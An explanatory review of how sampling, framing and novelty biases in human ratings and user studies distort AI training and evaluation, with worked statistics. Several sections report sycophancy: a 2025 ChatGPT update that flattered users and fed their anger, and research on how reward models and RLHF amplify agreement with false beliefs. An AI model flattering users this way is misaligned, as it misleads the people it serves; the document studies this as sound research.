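# Biases in human studies of AI: who takes part, what they are told and how long they use the system

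## How human judgments are used to train and test AI

Developers use human judgments to train artificial intelligence (AI) models, adjusting a model until it produces the kind of output that people favoured. Researchers also use these judgments to test finished systems, and conclude from them that people trust a system, would accept it at work, or find that it does what they want. The judgments are simple, such as a choice between two replies, a score from 1 to 7, a click on a thumbs-up button, or a decision to follow or ignore a piece of advice.

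Training and testing both go wrong when the human judgments are systematically biased. The people who made the judgments may differ from the people who will use the system. The description of the system or the wording of the question may have pushed them toward an answer. Or they may have judged the system only ten minutes after first using it.

### From ratings to a trained model

A chatbot starts out as a language model, a program trained on a huge body of writing to predict the next piece of text. At that stage it continues text and does not reliably answer questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) gives the example of Llama 3.1 405B, a large model from Meta. Given the start of a sentence about who was US president in 2006, the untuned model produced George W. Bush's name and then continued with text about gambling law and plant breeders' rights. Reinforcement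 learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the best-known way to turn such a model into an assistant. It uses people's recorded judgments to train the model to produce outputs those people would favour.

OpenAI established the standard method with InstructGPT, a predecessor of ChatGPT, which Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) describe in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. The company used a screening test to hire 40 contractors. They first wrote good answers themselves, and OpenAI trained its GPT-3 model to imitate them, using about 13,000 prompts. The contractors then worked as raters, ranking several outputs for the same prompt. Their rankings, covering about 33,000 prompts, are an example of preference data, which records which AI responses people preferred or how people scored them.

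OpenAI then used the rankings to train a reward model, a second model that takes in a prompt and a response and predicts, as a single number, how highly people would rate the response. (The usual formula, the Bradley-Terry model, turns the difference between two such numbers into the probability that a rater prefers one response to the other.) In the last step, the language model wrote answers to about 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored them, and a training algorithm made high-scoring answers more likely. No person judged the answers in this step. If the 40 contractors shared a preference for long answers, for example, the reward model could learn that preference and apply it to every answer it scored.

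Raters preferred the outputs of a small InstructGPT model to those of a GPT-3 model more than 100 times its size. Raters who had supplied no training data preferred InstructGPT's outputs at about the same rate. But Ouyang and colleagues wrote that the training procedure fits the model to the preferences of "a specific group of people", mostly the contractors and OpenAI's researchers, and they did not claim to have captured human values in general.

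Direct preference optimization (DPO), a method from 2023, trains the language model directly on the recorded pairs, without a reward model. It makes the model more likely to write the preferred response relative to the rejected one, so a bias in the preference data can still affect the model.

Preference data hold limited information. Lambert points out that the preferred response need only be better than the alternative on the screen, and both may be wrong. Some early teams had raters mark how strongly they preferred a response on an eight-point scale, but trained only on which response won. RLHF is also only one part of how developers now finish a model. They also train on problems with checkable answers and replace some human ratings with ratings from other AI models. Outsiders do not know the mix of human and AI ratings behind the latest systems, so it is hard for them to tell how much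 flaws in the human ratings affect those systems.

Are 40 contractors too few, or the wrong people? That depends on what their judgments are supposed to stand for, and Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, separates three possibilities:

- Raters may extend the developer's own judgment to cases that the staff have no time to decide. A good rater is then someone who guesses what the developer would say, and it hardly matters whether the pool of raters resembles the public.
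- Raters may supply evidence. If the question is whether an answer is true, expertise counts. If it is what a community finds offensive, the pool has to reflect the community or know it well.
- Raters may have some authority over the system because they represent the wider population, in which case a random or representative pool is essential.

Coyne finds that developers rarely make clear which of these they mean. This matters because a pool of raters is skewed only relative to a target population, the people a conclusion is supposed to apply to.

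### Studies, leaderboards and buttons

Human judgments are also used in three settings outside RLHF. One is the user study, run in a laboratory or online. Researchers recruit participants, give them a task with an AI system, and record what they do and what they say about it. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four such studies. In the first, 123 psychology undergraduates answered 30 questions, mostly on physics, probability and logic, and then discussed five of them with a chatbot. In the first four conversations, the chatbot argued for the correct answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the student's group. Students could change their answer after each conversation, and the researchers counted how often the chatbot had persuaded them. A closing questionnaire asked what they thought of the chatbot.

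Public leaderboards rank models using votes from visitors rather than recruited judges. On Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena), a visitor types a question, reads answers from two models whose names the site hides, and votes for one or declares a tie.

Companies also collect human judgments through feedback buttons in their products. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes two uses for the thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks in ChatGPT. Before a release, the company gives the new version to a small number of users and looks at their clicks, their choices between paired responses and how much they use it. In at least one update, it also used the clicks as a reward signal in training. Using the clicks for both purposes is risky because any bias in them shapes the model and also distorts the test that should detect the problem.

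### The three biases

Sampling bias arises when the people who answer differ from the target population in a way that affects their answers. For example, a café that asks only its regulars about its coffee will get mostly favorable answers, because people who dislike the coffee tend not to come back.

A framing effect is a change in people's answers that comes from how someone describes a system or words a question, while the substance stays the same. Shoppers tend to think better of minced beef labelled "80% lean" than of the same beef labelled "20% fat". In AI studies, the framing might be in the sentence that introduces the chatbot. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) reports one such effect in its title. The framing might also be in the rating instruction. For example, a rater can reasonably answer "Is this offensive?"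 and "Would most people find this offensive?" differently.

A novelty effect is a temporary change in how people use or judge something because it is new to them. For example, someone who buys a bread maker may bake every day for a fortnight and then stop. *SPHERE* (2025), a checklist for evaluating systems that people and AI operate together, warns that tests lasting minutes or hours are open to this bias. *Novelty and Primacy* (2021), a paper on online experiments, contrasts the novelty effect with the primacy effect, in which engagement starts low and grows over time. A short test can therefore also underestimate how much people will come to use or like a system.

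### Error that more data does not remove

Any average of people's answers is off by some amount because of chance, and asking another fifty people would change it slightly. This random error shrinks as the number of answers grows. Bias pushes the average in the same direction each time, so collecting more answers in the same way does not reduce the bias.

The clearest demonstration that a large sample can still be biased comes from outside AI, because measuring the bias requires knowing the true answer. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) compared three surveys of COVID-19 vaccination with official counts of first doses. One survey recruited through Facebook and drew about 250,000 responses a week. By May 2021 it overestimated uptake by 17 percentage points. A panel of about 1,000 people, recruited by post from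 a random sample of addresses, was off by about 4 points. Part of the reason was that the Facebook survey had too few people without a college degree, who were less likely to have had the vaccine, and did not correct for this.

The big survey's size made the problem worse in one way, because it gave a wrong estimate a margin of error close to zero. Bradley and colleagues estimated that the survey's effective sample size in April 2021 was below 10, meaning that a truly random sample of fewer than ten people would have been as accurate.

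A skewed pool of participants can also put items in the wrong order, and the order is all that a leaderboard needs to get right. In March 2021 the Facebook survey's ranking of US states by vaccination barely matched the official ranking (a correlation of 0.31, where 1 is perfect agreement), though by May the correlation had risen to 0.78. Bias doesn't change a ranking if it affects every item about equally, but researchers have to check that it does.

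Larger samples also don't remove the biases caused by framing and novelty. If every participant reads that the chatbot is an expert system, a study with ten thousand participants will estimate very precisely how people judge a chatbot with that label, but the estimate may not hold for the same chatbot without it.

### Right for the participants, wrong for others

A finding may be false even for the people in the study, or it may be true of them but not of anyone else. Researchers call protection against the first problem internal validity and protection against the second external validity.

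Internal validity is about whether the AI system or feature under test caused the difference between the groups. Gipiškis and colleagues (2026), in *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, list threats that are particular to AI, such as members of the group without AI secretly using a chatbot, or the developer updating the model halfway through the study. An older threat is attrition, the loss of participants during a study. If people who dislike a system drop out, the average opinion among those who remain rises even though nobody has changed their mind. External validity is about which people, tasks, settings and versions of the system the finding applies to. Convenience samples (people chosen because they were easy to recruit) and short, artificial tasks both threaten it.

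In their chatbot experiment, Jones and colleagues randomly assigned undergraduates to groups, which gives good support to the claim that a chatbot's record of accuracy changed how far these students moved toward its view. A later experiment recruited US adults online, with a mean age of about 37, compared with 22 for the students. A good record again made the chatbot more persuasive. Participants agreed with it on the final question 90% of the time when it had been right throughout, and 55% when it had been right half the time. This supports a wider claim, but the model had also changed, from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5, because the older one was no longer available. Quiz questions in a session of about 40 minutes also provide little evidence about how someone would respond to an assistant they had consulted for a year.

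Researchers often have to trade internal validity against external validity. *StudyAlign* (2025), a paper on software for running online studies, describes the common view that laboratory studies have high internal and low external validity, while field studies have the reverse.

Sampling bias and novelty mainly damage external validity. Participants may really like the system, but other people may not, and the participants' own enthusiasm may fade with use. Framing can damage external or internal validity. When all participants read the same flattering description, the result may not hold for users who never see it. When only the group with the new system reads it, researchers can't tell whether the system or the description made the difference.

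### Trust, reliance, acceptance and alignment

A study can pass both tests and still measure the wrong thing. This happens often in AI research because several different ideas have similar names.

Trust is an attitude that researchers usually measure with a questionnaire, while reliance is behaviour, such as taking the system's advice. Because more reliance is not always better, *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews studies of appropriate reliance, which means recognising and following correct advice while rejecting incorrect advice. A person who follows every suggestion from a system that is right 80% of the time relies on it heavily but does not separate its correct advice from its incorrect advice.

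Acceptance is willingness to adopt a system. *Trust in AI emerges from distrust in humans* (2025) summarises the traditional models of acceptance, which are based on perceived usefulness, ease of use and intention to use. Intention to use is people's own prediction of whether they will use a system. To measure continued use, a study has to follow them over time, for example by checking whether they still open the program after three months. Alignment is a property of the system. Ouyang and colleagues call a model aligned if it acts in accordance with the user's intentions, including unspoken ones such as not wanting to be told falsehoods.

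People's stated trust in AI only partly predicts how much they rely on it. In a user study for *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants' scores on a trust questionnaire correlated only moderately with how often they followed the AI's advice (r = 0.425), accounting for about 18% of the variation in behaviour. Students interviewed for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) had a low opinion of AI's accuracy but relied on it anyway, because it was available late at night and they feared looking incompetent in front of human experts. A plausible reason for the gap is that convenience and embarrassment affect reliance without affecting trust, though interviews cannot show how common this is.

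Jones and colleagues found a similar split in an experiment where a chatbot argued against an answer that participants had got right and felt sure of. Among people who never learned the correct answers, 48% gave way to a chatbot that had been wrong in every earlier conversation, and 38% to one that had been right in every one, a difference small enough to be chance. But the two groups differed in how deceptive they rated the chatbot. A researcher with only the questionnaire would have concluded that people notice a bad adviser, and would have missed that they gave way to it no less often than to a good one.

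*Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) notes that records of real conversations contain what users type after each AI response but little about their beliefs or later decisions.

The biggest leap is to infer that a model is aligned because people approve of it. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) tested whether one model, given different instructions, kept to its answers when a simulated user pushed back. The model scored 81.9% when told to put accuracy first, 59.6% with no special instructions and 8.7% when told to agree with the user. About 400 people then used one version each to discuss policy questions or get comments on an email. Those who used the accuracy-first version rated it as less respectful and less satisfying than other participants rated theirs. Participants could notice when the model disagreed with them, but they never saw the test scores and the policy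 questions had no correct answers, so the ratings do not prove that people dislike accuracy.

The versions built to agree received no better ratings than the ordinary one, perhaps because the ordinary one already agreed with users' stated views 71.7% of the time on one benchmark. However, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) found that participants rated agreeable responses 9% higher in quality than responses from a version that held back agreement.

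Researchers call this habit of flattering and agreeing with users sycophancy. In April 2025, OpenAI released a sycophantic update to ChatGPT. It had tested the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model felt "slightly" off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' response. Three days after the release, it began to withdraw the update because the model was endorsing people's doubts, feeding their anger and urging them to act impulsively. OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy at the time.

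## What statistical theory predicts about small, skewed and short studies

Arithmetic alone shows some of the ways human judgments can mislead and how large the errors can get. The worked examples use invented numbers to keep the sums easy. They show what would happen if raters behaved in a certain way, but data are needed to find out whether real raters do.

### A preference that reverses

The Bradley-Terry model gives every response a score, r. The probability that a rater prefers response 1 to response 2 is

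P(1 beats 2) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r₁ − r₂)))

where e is about 2.718. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two gives 88%. Training a reward model runs the formula backwards. If a share p of raters preferred response 1, its lead is the natural logarithm of p / (1 − p), a quantity called the log-odds.

Suppose two groups of people use a chatbot. Members of group A prefer response 1 to response 2 with probability 0.8, and members of group B do so with probability 0.3. The developer recruits a pool of raters that is 70% group A. Response 1 then wins 65% of the comparisons (0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.3), and the reward model scores it 0.62 higher than response 2. But only 30% of the chatbot's users belong to group A. Among all users, response 1 would win 45% of the comparisons, which corresponds to a score 0.20 lower than response 2's. The developer therefore trains the model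 toward response 1 when most users prefer response 2, even though the raters were careful and honest.

Collecting more labels from the same pool doesn't help. With 1,000 independent labels, the margin of error around the 65% is about 3 percentage points. With 100,000 it is 0.3 points, but the true figure is still 20 points away. A random sample of six users would typically be off by about 20 points too, so the effective sample size of the 100,000 labels is about six.

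The reversal happens only because the groups disagree about which response is better. If group B preferred response 1 with probability 0.6, every mix of the two groups would put response 1 ahead, and a skewed pool would distort only the size of the lead. Only measurement can show how much real groups of raters differ, and on which topics.

### Why a slight tilt outweighs a large sample

Meng, in *Statistical paradises and paradoxes in big data (I)*, analysed this problem for surveys in general. The error in a survey average is the product of three things:

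error = ρ × √((1 − f) / f) × σ

Here σ is how much people's answers vary, f is the share of the population that answered, and ρ, the data defect correlation, is the correlation between answering the survey and giving a particular answer. If the chatbot has a million users and the developer has one label from each of 1,000 raters, the 20-point error corresponds to a correlation of only 0.013. Being a rater can't correlate strongly with anything, because almost nobody in the population is one, but the middle term multiplies this small correlation by 32.

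Meng applied this to polling before the 2016 US presidential election. Answers from 2.3 million people, 1% of eligible voters, would have estimated Donald Trump's support about as well as a random sample of 400. Chooi (2026), in *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll*, repeated the analysis with a 60,000-person survey from 2024. The state samples ranged from 85 people to 4,222 in Texas, but each was equivalent to a random sample of only 12 to 22 people, with Texas at 19.

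Those figures probably overstate the problem somewhat, because they compare all respondents, including nonvoters, with the votes cast. Among confirmed voters, the correlation was closer to zero (−0.0030 instead of −0.0044), though Trump voters were still under-represented.

*Big data, big problems* (2021) is a reply from the team that ran one of the COVID-19 vaccination surveys Bradley and colleagues criticised. It agrees that a large sample doesn't solve every problem, but objects that the correlation covers only sampling bias, while surveys have other sources of error, and that no single number can show whether a survey suits every purpose. A survey can be wrong about the level of something and still be useful for tracking a trend. AI ratings could likewise be useful for tracking changes between versions of a chatbot, as long as the skew stays the same.

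Being small does not make a survey more accurate. Bradley and colleagues checked three other small or medium-sized online surveys, and two of them also missed the official vaccination figure. But a small sample at least has a wide margin of error, which shows readers that its estimate is uncertain.

### What reweighting costs

If the developer knows which group each rater belongs to, post-stratification can correct the bias in the first example by making each group count in proportion to its share of users. With 1,000 raters, each of the 700 from group A gets a weight of 0.43 (0.3 / 0.7), and each of the 300 from group B gets 2.33 (0.7 / 0.3). The weighted share preferring response 1 is then 45%, the correct figure.

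The price is precision. A standard formula for the effective sample size divides the square of the total weight by the sum of the squared weights:

1,000² / (700 × 0.43² + 300 × 2.33²) ≈ 568

(The 568 comes from the unrounded weights.) The 300 raters from group B now account for 70% of the result, so their individual quirks matter more, but 568 is still much better than six.

The repair works only if the group B members who become raters resemble those who don't, which is a strong assumption. Perhaps the ones who sign up are keener on technology and prefer response 1 with probability 0.45 instead of 0.3. The weighted figure is then 55.5%, so response 1 wins again, and no one could detect the mistake from the data.

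Chooi's election survey ran into this difficulty. The organisers chose respondents to resemble a random sample of US adults on characteristics such as gender and race, but the survey still understated Trump's support. Weights that included how people had voted removed most of the error, but nobody can calculate those until after the election. Chooi also corrected the 2024 figures using the average data defect correlation from 2016. This cut the typical error in estimates of Trump's state vote shares from 13 percentage points to 5, because the bias was similar in both years. AI developers can seldom make this correction because they have no equivalent of an election result to show what all of a chatbot's users would have preferred.

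### Forty raters and forty thousand labels

Labels from one person tend to resemble each other. Someone who likes long answers will keep liking them, so each extra label from that person adds little information about what other people like. Statisticians measure this resemblance with the within-rater correlation, which is 0 if a person's labels are no more alike than labels from different people, and 1 if they are identical. If every rater gives m labels, the effective sample size is the total number of labels divided by 1 + (m − 1) × the correlation.

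If 40 raters, the number OpenAI hired for InstructGPT, each gave 1,000 labels with a hypothetical correlation of 0.05, the divisor would be 50.95. The 40,000 labels would then be equivalent to about 785 independent ones. More labels from the same raters would add almost nothing, because the effective sample size cannot exceed 800 (40 / 0.05). If 4,000 raters gave ten labels each, the total would still be 40,000, but it would be equivalent to about 27,600 independent labels.

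*Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025) proves a related result for reward models. With a fixed number of raters, some error remains however many examples each rater supplies, and only adding raters can reduce it. The paper's upper limit on the error is lowest when every example comes from a new rater. But a developer has to find, train and pay each rater, so collecting only one label from each would be expensive.

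Small sample size is a separate problem from skew. An estimate from forty people drawn at random from all users would be unbiased but could be too high or too low, while an estimate from forty people at one contracting firm could be both imprecise and biased.

### Small user studies exaggerate

User studies often have far fewer participants than a training project has labels. A study might compare 12 people who use a new interface with 12 who don't. If the interface raises satisfaction by 0.3 standard deviations (a measure of how much individuals differ), chance will typically shift the measured difference by about 0.41 standard deviations, which is more than the true effect.

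Researchers usually call a result statistically significant if chance alone would produce one at least that large less than 5% of the time. With 12 people per group, the measured difference has to reach about 0.85 standard deviations to qualify. If the true difference is about 0.3 standard deviations, a study of this size has about a 10% chance of getting a significant result. This probability is called the study's power. A significant result in the right direction would overstate the true difference at least 2.8 times, because smaller estimates don't count as significant. Reaching the conventional 80% power would take about 175 people per group.

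Gelman and Carlin (2014) proposed in *Beyond Power Calculations* that researchers calculate two quantities besides power. The exaggeration ratio is the average factor by which a statistically significant estimate overstates the size of the true effect, and the Type S error rate is the probability that a significant estimate has the wrong sign. At 80% power, the exaggeration ratio is only 1.12 and Type S errors almost never occur. Exaggeration becomes a problem below about 50% power, and Type S errors become a problem below about 10%.

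Even a study with thousands of participants can be too small if the effect it measures is tiny. Gelman and Carlin's main example is a survey of 2,972 people in which the most attractive parents had girls as first children 56% of the time, compared with 48% for other parents. Most known influences on the sex ratio change it by about one percentage point or less. If the true difference were one point, a statistically significant result from this survey would have the wrong sign 19% of the time and would overstate the size of the effect by a factor of about eight. Comparisons between two similar versions of a chatbot may have the same problem, because people's experiences of them could differ very little.

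The calculation needs a guess at the true effect, and Gelman and Carlin insist that the guess come from outside the study. In the example of 12 people per group, a researcher who got a barely significant result and used the inflated effect of 0.85 as the guess would overestimate the study's power, putting it at 50%.

*Type S and M errors as a "rhetorical tool"* (Lakens, 2025) argues that the Type S error is a confused idea and that the calculations don't help researchers design studies. Lakens would rather teach critical effect sizes, meaning the smallest measured difference that would count as significant. Gelman replied that researchers should include such calculations when planning a study, and that they remain useful for understanding what happens when significant results are selected. The dispute changes little for small AI studies. The 0.85 in the example is a critical effect size,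 so if the true effect is a plausible 0.3, any significant result will exaggerate its size.

The exaggeration comes from selecting results. If researchers published every study, whether significant or not, the average across studies would be about right.

### When a description cancels out

The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two scores, which gives some protection against framing effects. Suppose a study tells raters that both responses come from "an expert assistant", and this raises their score for each by 0.5. The difference is then (r₁ + 0.5) − (r₂ + 0.5), which still equals r₁ − r₂. As Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia note in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026), comparisons determine rewards only up to an added constant.

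If only one response carries the label, the bonus remains in the difference between the two scores. In the first example, response 1 trailed by 0.20 among users and won 45% of the time. If an expert label adds 0.5 to response 1's score alone, it leads by 0.30 and wins 57% of the time.

Researchers can therefore protect a comparison by describing both systems in the same words and hiding which is which, but the bias from the description does not always cancel out. Many user studies ask people to score a single system from 1 to 7, so there is no second score to subtract and the whole bias stays in the average. A description can also help one response more than another. People who believe they are reading a medical expert may reward a confident tone, and if the label adds 0.5 to the score of a confident reply and 0.1 to that of a cautious one, the confident reply gains 0.4 relative to the cautious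 one. Raters may also recognise a well-known chatbot by its style even when its name is hidden.

The effect of changing the rating instruction may not cancel at all when two responses are compared, because "Which reply is more helpful?" and "Which reply is safer?" are different questions. Giving all raters the same instruction for both responses only ensures that they all answer the same question.

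### Judging a system in its first weeks

Novelty works like a description bonus that wears off. Consider an old system that its users rate at 4.0 out of 5, and a new one that is worth 3.8 to people once they are used to it. At first the new system also gets a novelty bonus of 0.6, which halves every week:

rating in week t = 3.8 + 0.6 × (1/2)^t

| Week | New system | Old system | Average of the new system's ratings so far |
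|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.40 | 4.00 | 4.40 |
| 1 | 4.10 | 4.00 | 4.25 |
| 2 | 3.95 | 4.00 | 4.15 |
| 3 | 3.88 | 4.00 | 4.08 |
| 4 | 3.84 | 4.00 | 4.03 |

A study on the first day finds the new system well ahead, however many people take part. By week two it has fallen behind. But a researcher who averages all the ratings from a month-long study still picks the wrong system, because the running average doesn't drop below 4.0 until the sixth weekly rating. Running a study for longer therefore helps little unless someone looks at the trend in the ratings.

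The half-life matters as much as the size of the bonus. If the bonus took six months to halve, the new system would stay ahead for about 41 weeks, and a month of data would show hardly any decline. In this formula, a primacy effect would be a negative bonus.

Attrition can hide the decline altogether. The average of 3.8 might come from equal numbers of people who settle at 4.8 and at 2.8. If half of the unhappy group quits, the average among those who remain is 4.13, and the new system appears permanently better than the old one.

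### What a single score leaves out

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, show that a large, representative pool of raters might not solve the training problem. The paper studies hidden context, which is anything that affects a rater's choice but isn't given to the reward model as input. This usually includes the rater's identity, the instructions the rater was following and any lapse of attention.

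They imagine a chatbot that advises school students on applying to US colleges. Its customers are mostly well off, and most would prefer it not to mention the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students. Training on their feedback makes the chatbot mention the grant less, which is slightly more convenient for most students but a serious loss to the few who need the money.

Better sampling would not necessarily help, because a comparison records which response a person prefers but not how much is at stake for them. In an invented example, 80% of users lose one point of usefulness when the chatbot mentions the grant, and 20% gain twenty points. Mentioning it is worth 3.2 points on average. But 80% of raters vote against it, giving a reward difference of −1.39, even if the pool has exactly the right share of low-income students.

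Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that a reward model in this situation learns to rank responses by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by its average probability of beating the others. The proof assumes unlimited data, comparisons spread evenly over all pairs, and a model that can assign any scores.

Under Borda count, the choice of which responses to show raters can decide the winner. Suppose 60% of raters rank three responses X, Y, Z, and the other 40% rank them Y, Z, X. Response X beats each rival 60% of the time, so its average win rate is 60%. Response Y beats X 40% of the time and Z every time, so its average is 70%. The reward model therefore scores Y highest, although a majority likes X best. If the developer had left Z out of the comparisons, X would have scored highest.

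Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that this gives raters who want to influence a model a reason to misreport their preferences. If everyone in the 60% majority pretended to prefer Z to Y, the average for Y would fall to 0.4, Z would get 0.5, and X would win. Such misreporting is probably a minor worry with paid contractors who have no stake in the outcome, but it is more serious in an open public vote.

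The result is not always harmful. If hidden context acts like random noise that affects all responses alike, the reward model still ranks them by average usefulness. But Siththaranjan and colleagues also proved that no method can guarantee that ranking from comparisons alone, however many it has. They don't claim that average usefulness is always the right goal, since it would give a small group with extreme preferences great influence.

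Developers could instead ask for scores, so that people can express how much they care. Averaging the scores would give average usefulness if people scored honestly and used the scale in the same way, but one rater's 70 may be another's 90. *PEBS* (2026), which proposes a method for calibrating reward models to individual raters, warns that simply pooling such scores produces a model of an average rater who matches no actual person.

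Siththaranjan and colleagues' remedy is to train a reward model that outputs a range of scores for each response, with a wider range where hidden context seems to matter. They tested it on public preference data from Anthropic, in which some raters had chosen the more helpful reply and others the less harmful one. A standard reward model trained on the mixture scored the harmful reply higher for 25.1% of jailbreaks, which are prompts written to trick a chatbot into breaking its rules. The new method let them score each reply by the low end of its range, which penalizes replies that one set of raters would have disliked. The best version scored the harmful reply higher for 13.4% of jailbreaks. It picked the more helpful reply to ordinary prompts 66.2% of the time, against 68.2% for the standard model.

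The researchers tested reward models but did not train chatbots with them. Still, the results show that mixing answers to two different rating instructions, without recording which instruction each answer followed, can affect safety.

### How training enlarges a bias

A reward model that slightly favours one kind of answer can produce a chatbot that gives that kind nearly every time. In an idealised version of RLHF, training multiplies the probability of each response by e^(β × reward), then rescales the probabilities to add up to one. β is how hard the developer optimises.

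In the first example, the skewed pool gave response 1 a lead of 0.62. If the original model wrote the two responses equally often, training with β = 1 would make it write response 1 in 65% of cases, matching the share of raters who preferred it. With β = 5, it would write response 1 in 96% of cases, so users would see the response most of them preferred only 4% of the time.

Shapira and colleagues analysed this mechanism for sycophancy and proved that training makes a behaviour more common exactly when, among the original model's responses, the behaviour is positively correlated with a weight that grows exponentially with reward. Light training makes sycophancy more common when responses that agree with a user's false belief get a higher average reward than responses that correct it. Heavier training depends more on the few responses with extremely high rewards, so it can have the opposite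 effect. If the original model almost never agrees with false beliefs, training has little sycophancy to amplify.

They then traced the difference in reward back to the raters. That difference depends only on comparisons between an agreeing and a correcting response, through the average log-odds that the agreeing response wins. The reward can therefore favour correction even when raters favour agreement most of the time. If an agreeing response won 60% of the time on nine pairs out of ten, but only 1% of the time on the tenth, the average log-odds would be slightly negative.

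Shapira and colleagues tested how often real reward models favour agreement by adding a user's mistaken belief to factual questions. For each prompt, they generated 64 responses that went along with the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with publicly available reward models. On roughly 30–40% of prompts, the responses that agreed got the higher average reward. They also had a model write several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest reward. Choosing from more answers made sycophancy more common on prompts where the reward favoured agreement and rarer on the others.

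The experiment supports the account of amplification more strongly than the claim that raters are to blame. A reward model might give a wrong answer a high score because raters liked agreement, or because the model failed to detect the error. The theory also assumes unlimited preference data and perfect optimisation, which no developer has.

Shapira and colleagues suggest subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever a response agrees with a false belief, and they derive the smallest penalty that would stop sycophancy from growing. This requires a reliable way to detect such agreement during training, which is hard when users only hint at their beliefs. They also conjecture, but did not test, that sycophancy will be worse when the person who wrote a prompt also rates the answers, because that person may hold the false belief it expresses.

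### Can working conditions bias the labels?

A rater's group membership is fairly stable, but their state of mind can change while they work. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) suggests that people who spend long periods labelling distressing material, under pressure and with little support, may come to prefer replies that offer immediate comfort and unconditional validation. Many raters work for the same few contracting firms under similar conditions, so this shift could push their labels in the same direction.

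Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk offer a hypothesis and a plan for testing it, and do not claim that psychological strain affected any particular model. The evidence of strain comes mostly from content moderation and safety labelling, where workers look at violent or abusive material. There is little direct evidence about people who compare chatbot replies.

A small bias in ratings could have a large effect after training. If 20% of labels came from raters under strain, and strain raised the preference for a comforting reply by 15 percentage points, the overall preference would rise by 3 points. A comforting reply that would otherwise have tied at 50% would win 53% of the time, a lead of 0.12 in log-odds. That lead is small for any one pair of replies, but if it appeared across all conversations about grief or loneliness, training with β = 10 would multiply the odds of a comforting reply by about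 3.3.

The shared conditions also reduce the effective sample size. With 1,000 raters in teams of 200, and a correlation of 0.1 between teammates' labels, the labels give about as much precision as 48 independent ones. Nobody has measured the real correlation. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk distinguish this effect from the 3-point shift, which would be just as large if all the raters worked independently. Correlation makes the bias harder to measure precisely, and checking for agreement won't reveal it, because raters who share a bias agree with each other.

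They make five predictions. One is that raters should increasingly prefer validating replies as they see more disturbing material, which only a company with records of individual raters could check. Another is that affected models should be unusually comforting on prompts about distress but not on neutral ones. Outsiders can test that, but a positive result would be weak evidence, since a developer might have deliberately made its chatbot comforting in sad conversations. The company records would be far more informative. If labels stayed stable over a rater's working hours, after allowing for changes in topic, model and instructions, that would cast serious doubt on the hypothesis.

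### Whom should the pool represent?

The first example treated 45% as the right answer because 45% of users preferred response 1. Whether it is right depends on the purpose of using raters, and the answer differs under Coyne's three models (extension, evidence and authority).

If raters extend the developer's own judgment, only the choices its staff would have made matter, not the 65% or the 45%. InstructGPT mostly followed this approach. OpenAI tested how well applicants agreed with its researchers, and treated agreement below 75% as a reason to reject them, though not an automatic one. Critics who want raters to represent the public would have to object to the developer's use of this approach.

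If raters supply evidence about what users prefer, the 45% is the target. It is irrelevant to questions of fact, where expertise counts. Finding out whom a response might harm calls for a diverse pool, which Coyne distinguishes from a representative one. A representative pool mirrors the population, while a diverse pool contains a wide range of people. If only 1% of users have a certain disability, a representative pool of 40 will probably include none of them, so researchers building a diverse pool would recruit some deliberately.

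If raters have authority over the system, the pool has to be representative and the developer has to accept the raters' decisions even when it disagrees. Some researchers have based training methods on ideas of fair representation. These methods weight raters as a civic lottery would select them (sortition) or train the model to do better for the group it serves worst (max-min training).

The choice also affects quality control. Developers often check raters by how well they agree with each other or with model answers written by staff. That makes sense when there is one correct answer, but when the aim is to learn what a divided public thinks, disagreement is part of the result. Removing raters who disagree then introduces the kind of skew the pool was supposed to avoid. In the first example, if the developer's staff mostly belonged to group A, screening for agreement with them would remove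 raters from group B.

Coyne gives an example of how vague instructions can mix the models. OpenAI asked InstructGPT's raters to make sure outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", without saying whether to apply company policy, community standards or their own views. Raters may therefore have answered different questions, which would be another hidden context. Coyne recommends splitting the work, so that a developer might ask trained staff about company policy, experts about facts, and a representative pool about what the public finds offensive.

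## Audits of who rates AI systems and who joins user studies

How much a skewed pool distorts the results depends on who is in it. Developers published at least some information about who was in some early rater pools, and other researchers have counted who took part in user studies across hundreds of papers.

### The first rater pools

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors for InstructGPT through Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers, and Scale AI, a data-labelling company. It screened applicants on how well they agreed with staff and how they replied to sensitive prompts. It also asked them which topics and cultural groups they felt able to recognise offensive speech for, because it wanted a team that could cover many groups but could not legally hire by demographic group.

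Ouyang and colleagues later sent the contractors a voluntary, anonymous survey, and 19 replied. About three quarters of the respondents were under 35, and nearly 90% had a university degree. By nationality, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American, and seven other countries had one respondent (5%) each. More than half the team did not reply, so the survey covers only part of this well-known pool.

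OpenAI hired and trained an earlier pool of raters to compare summaries for *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020). The 21 who answered a similar survey came from a range of countries but were more likely to be White and American. In the InstructGPT survey, about half described themselves as Southeast Asian. Since the makeup of the same company's raters changed this much in two years, one pool's makeup does not reliably predict the next.

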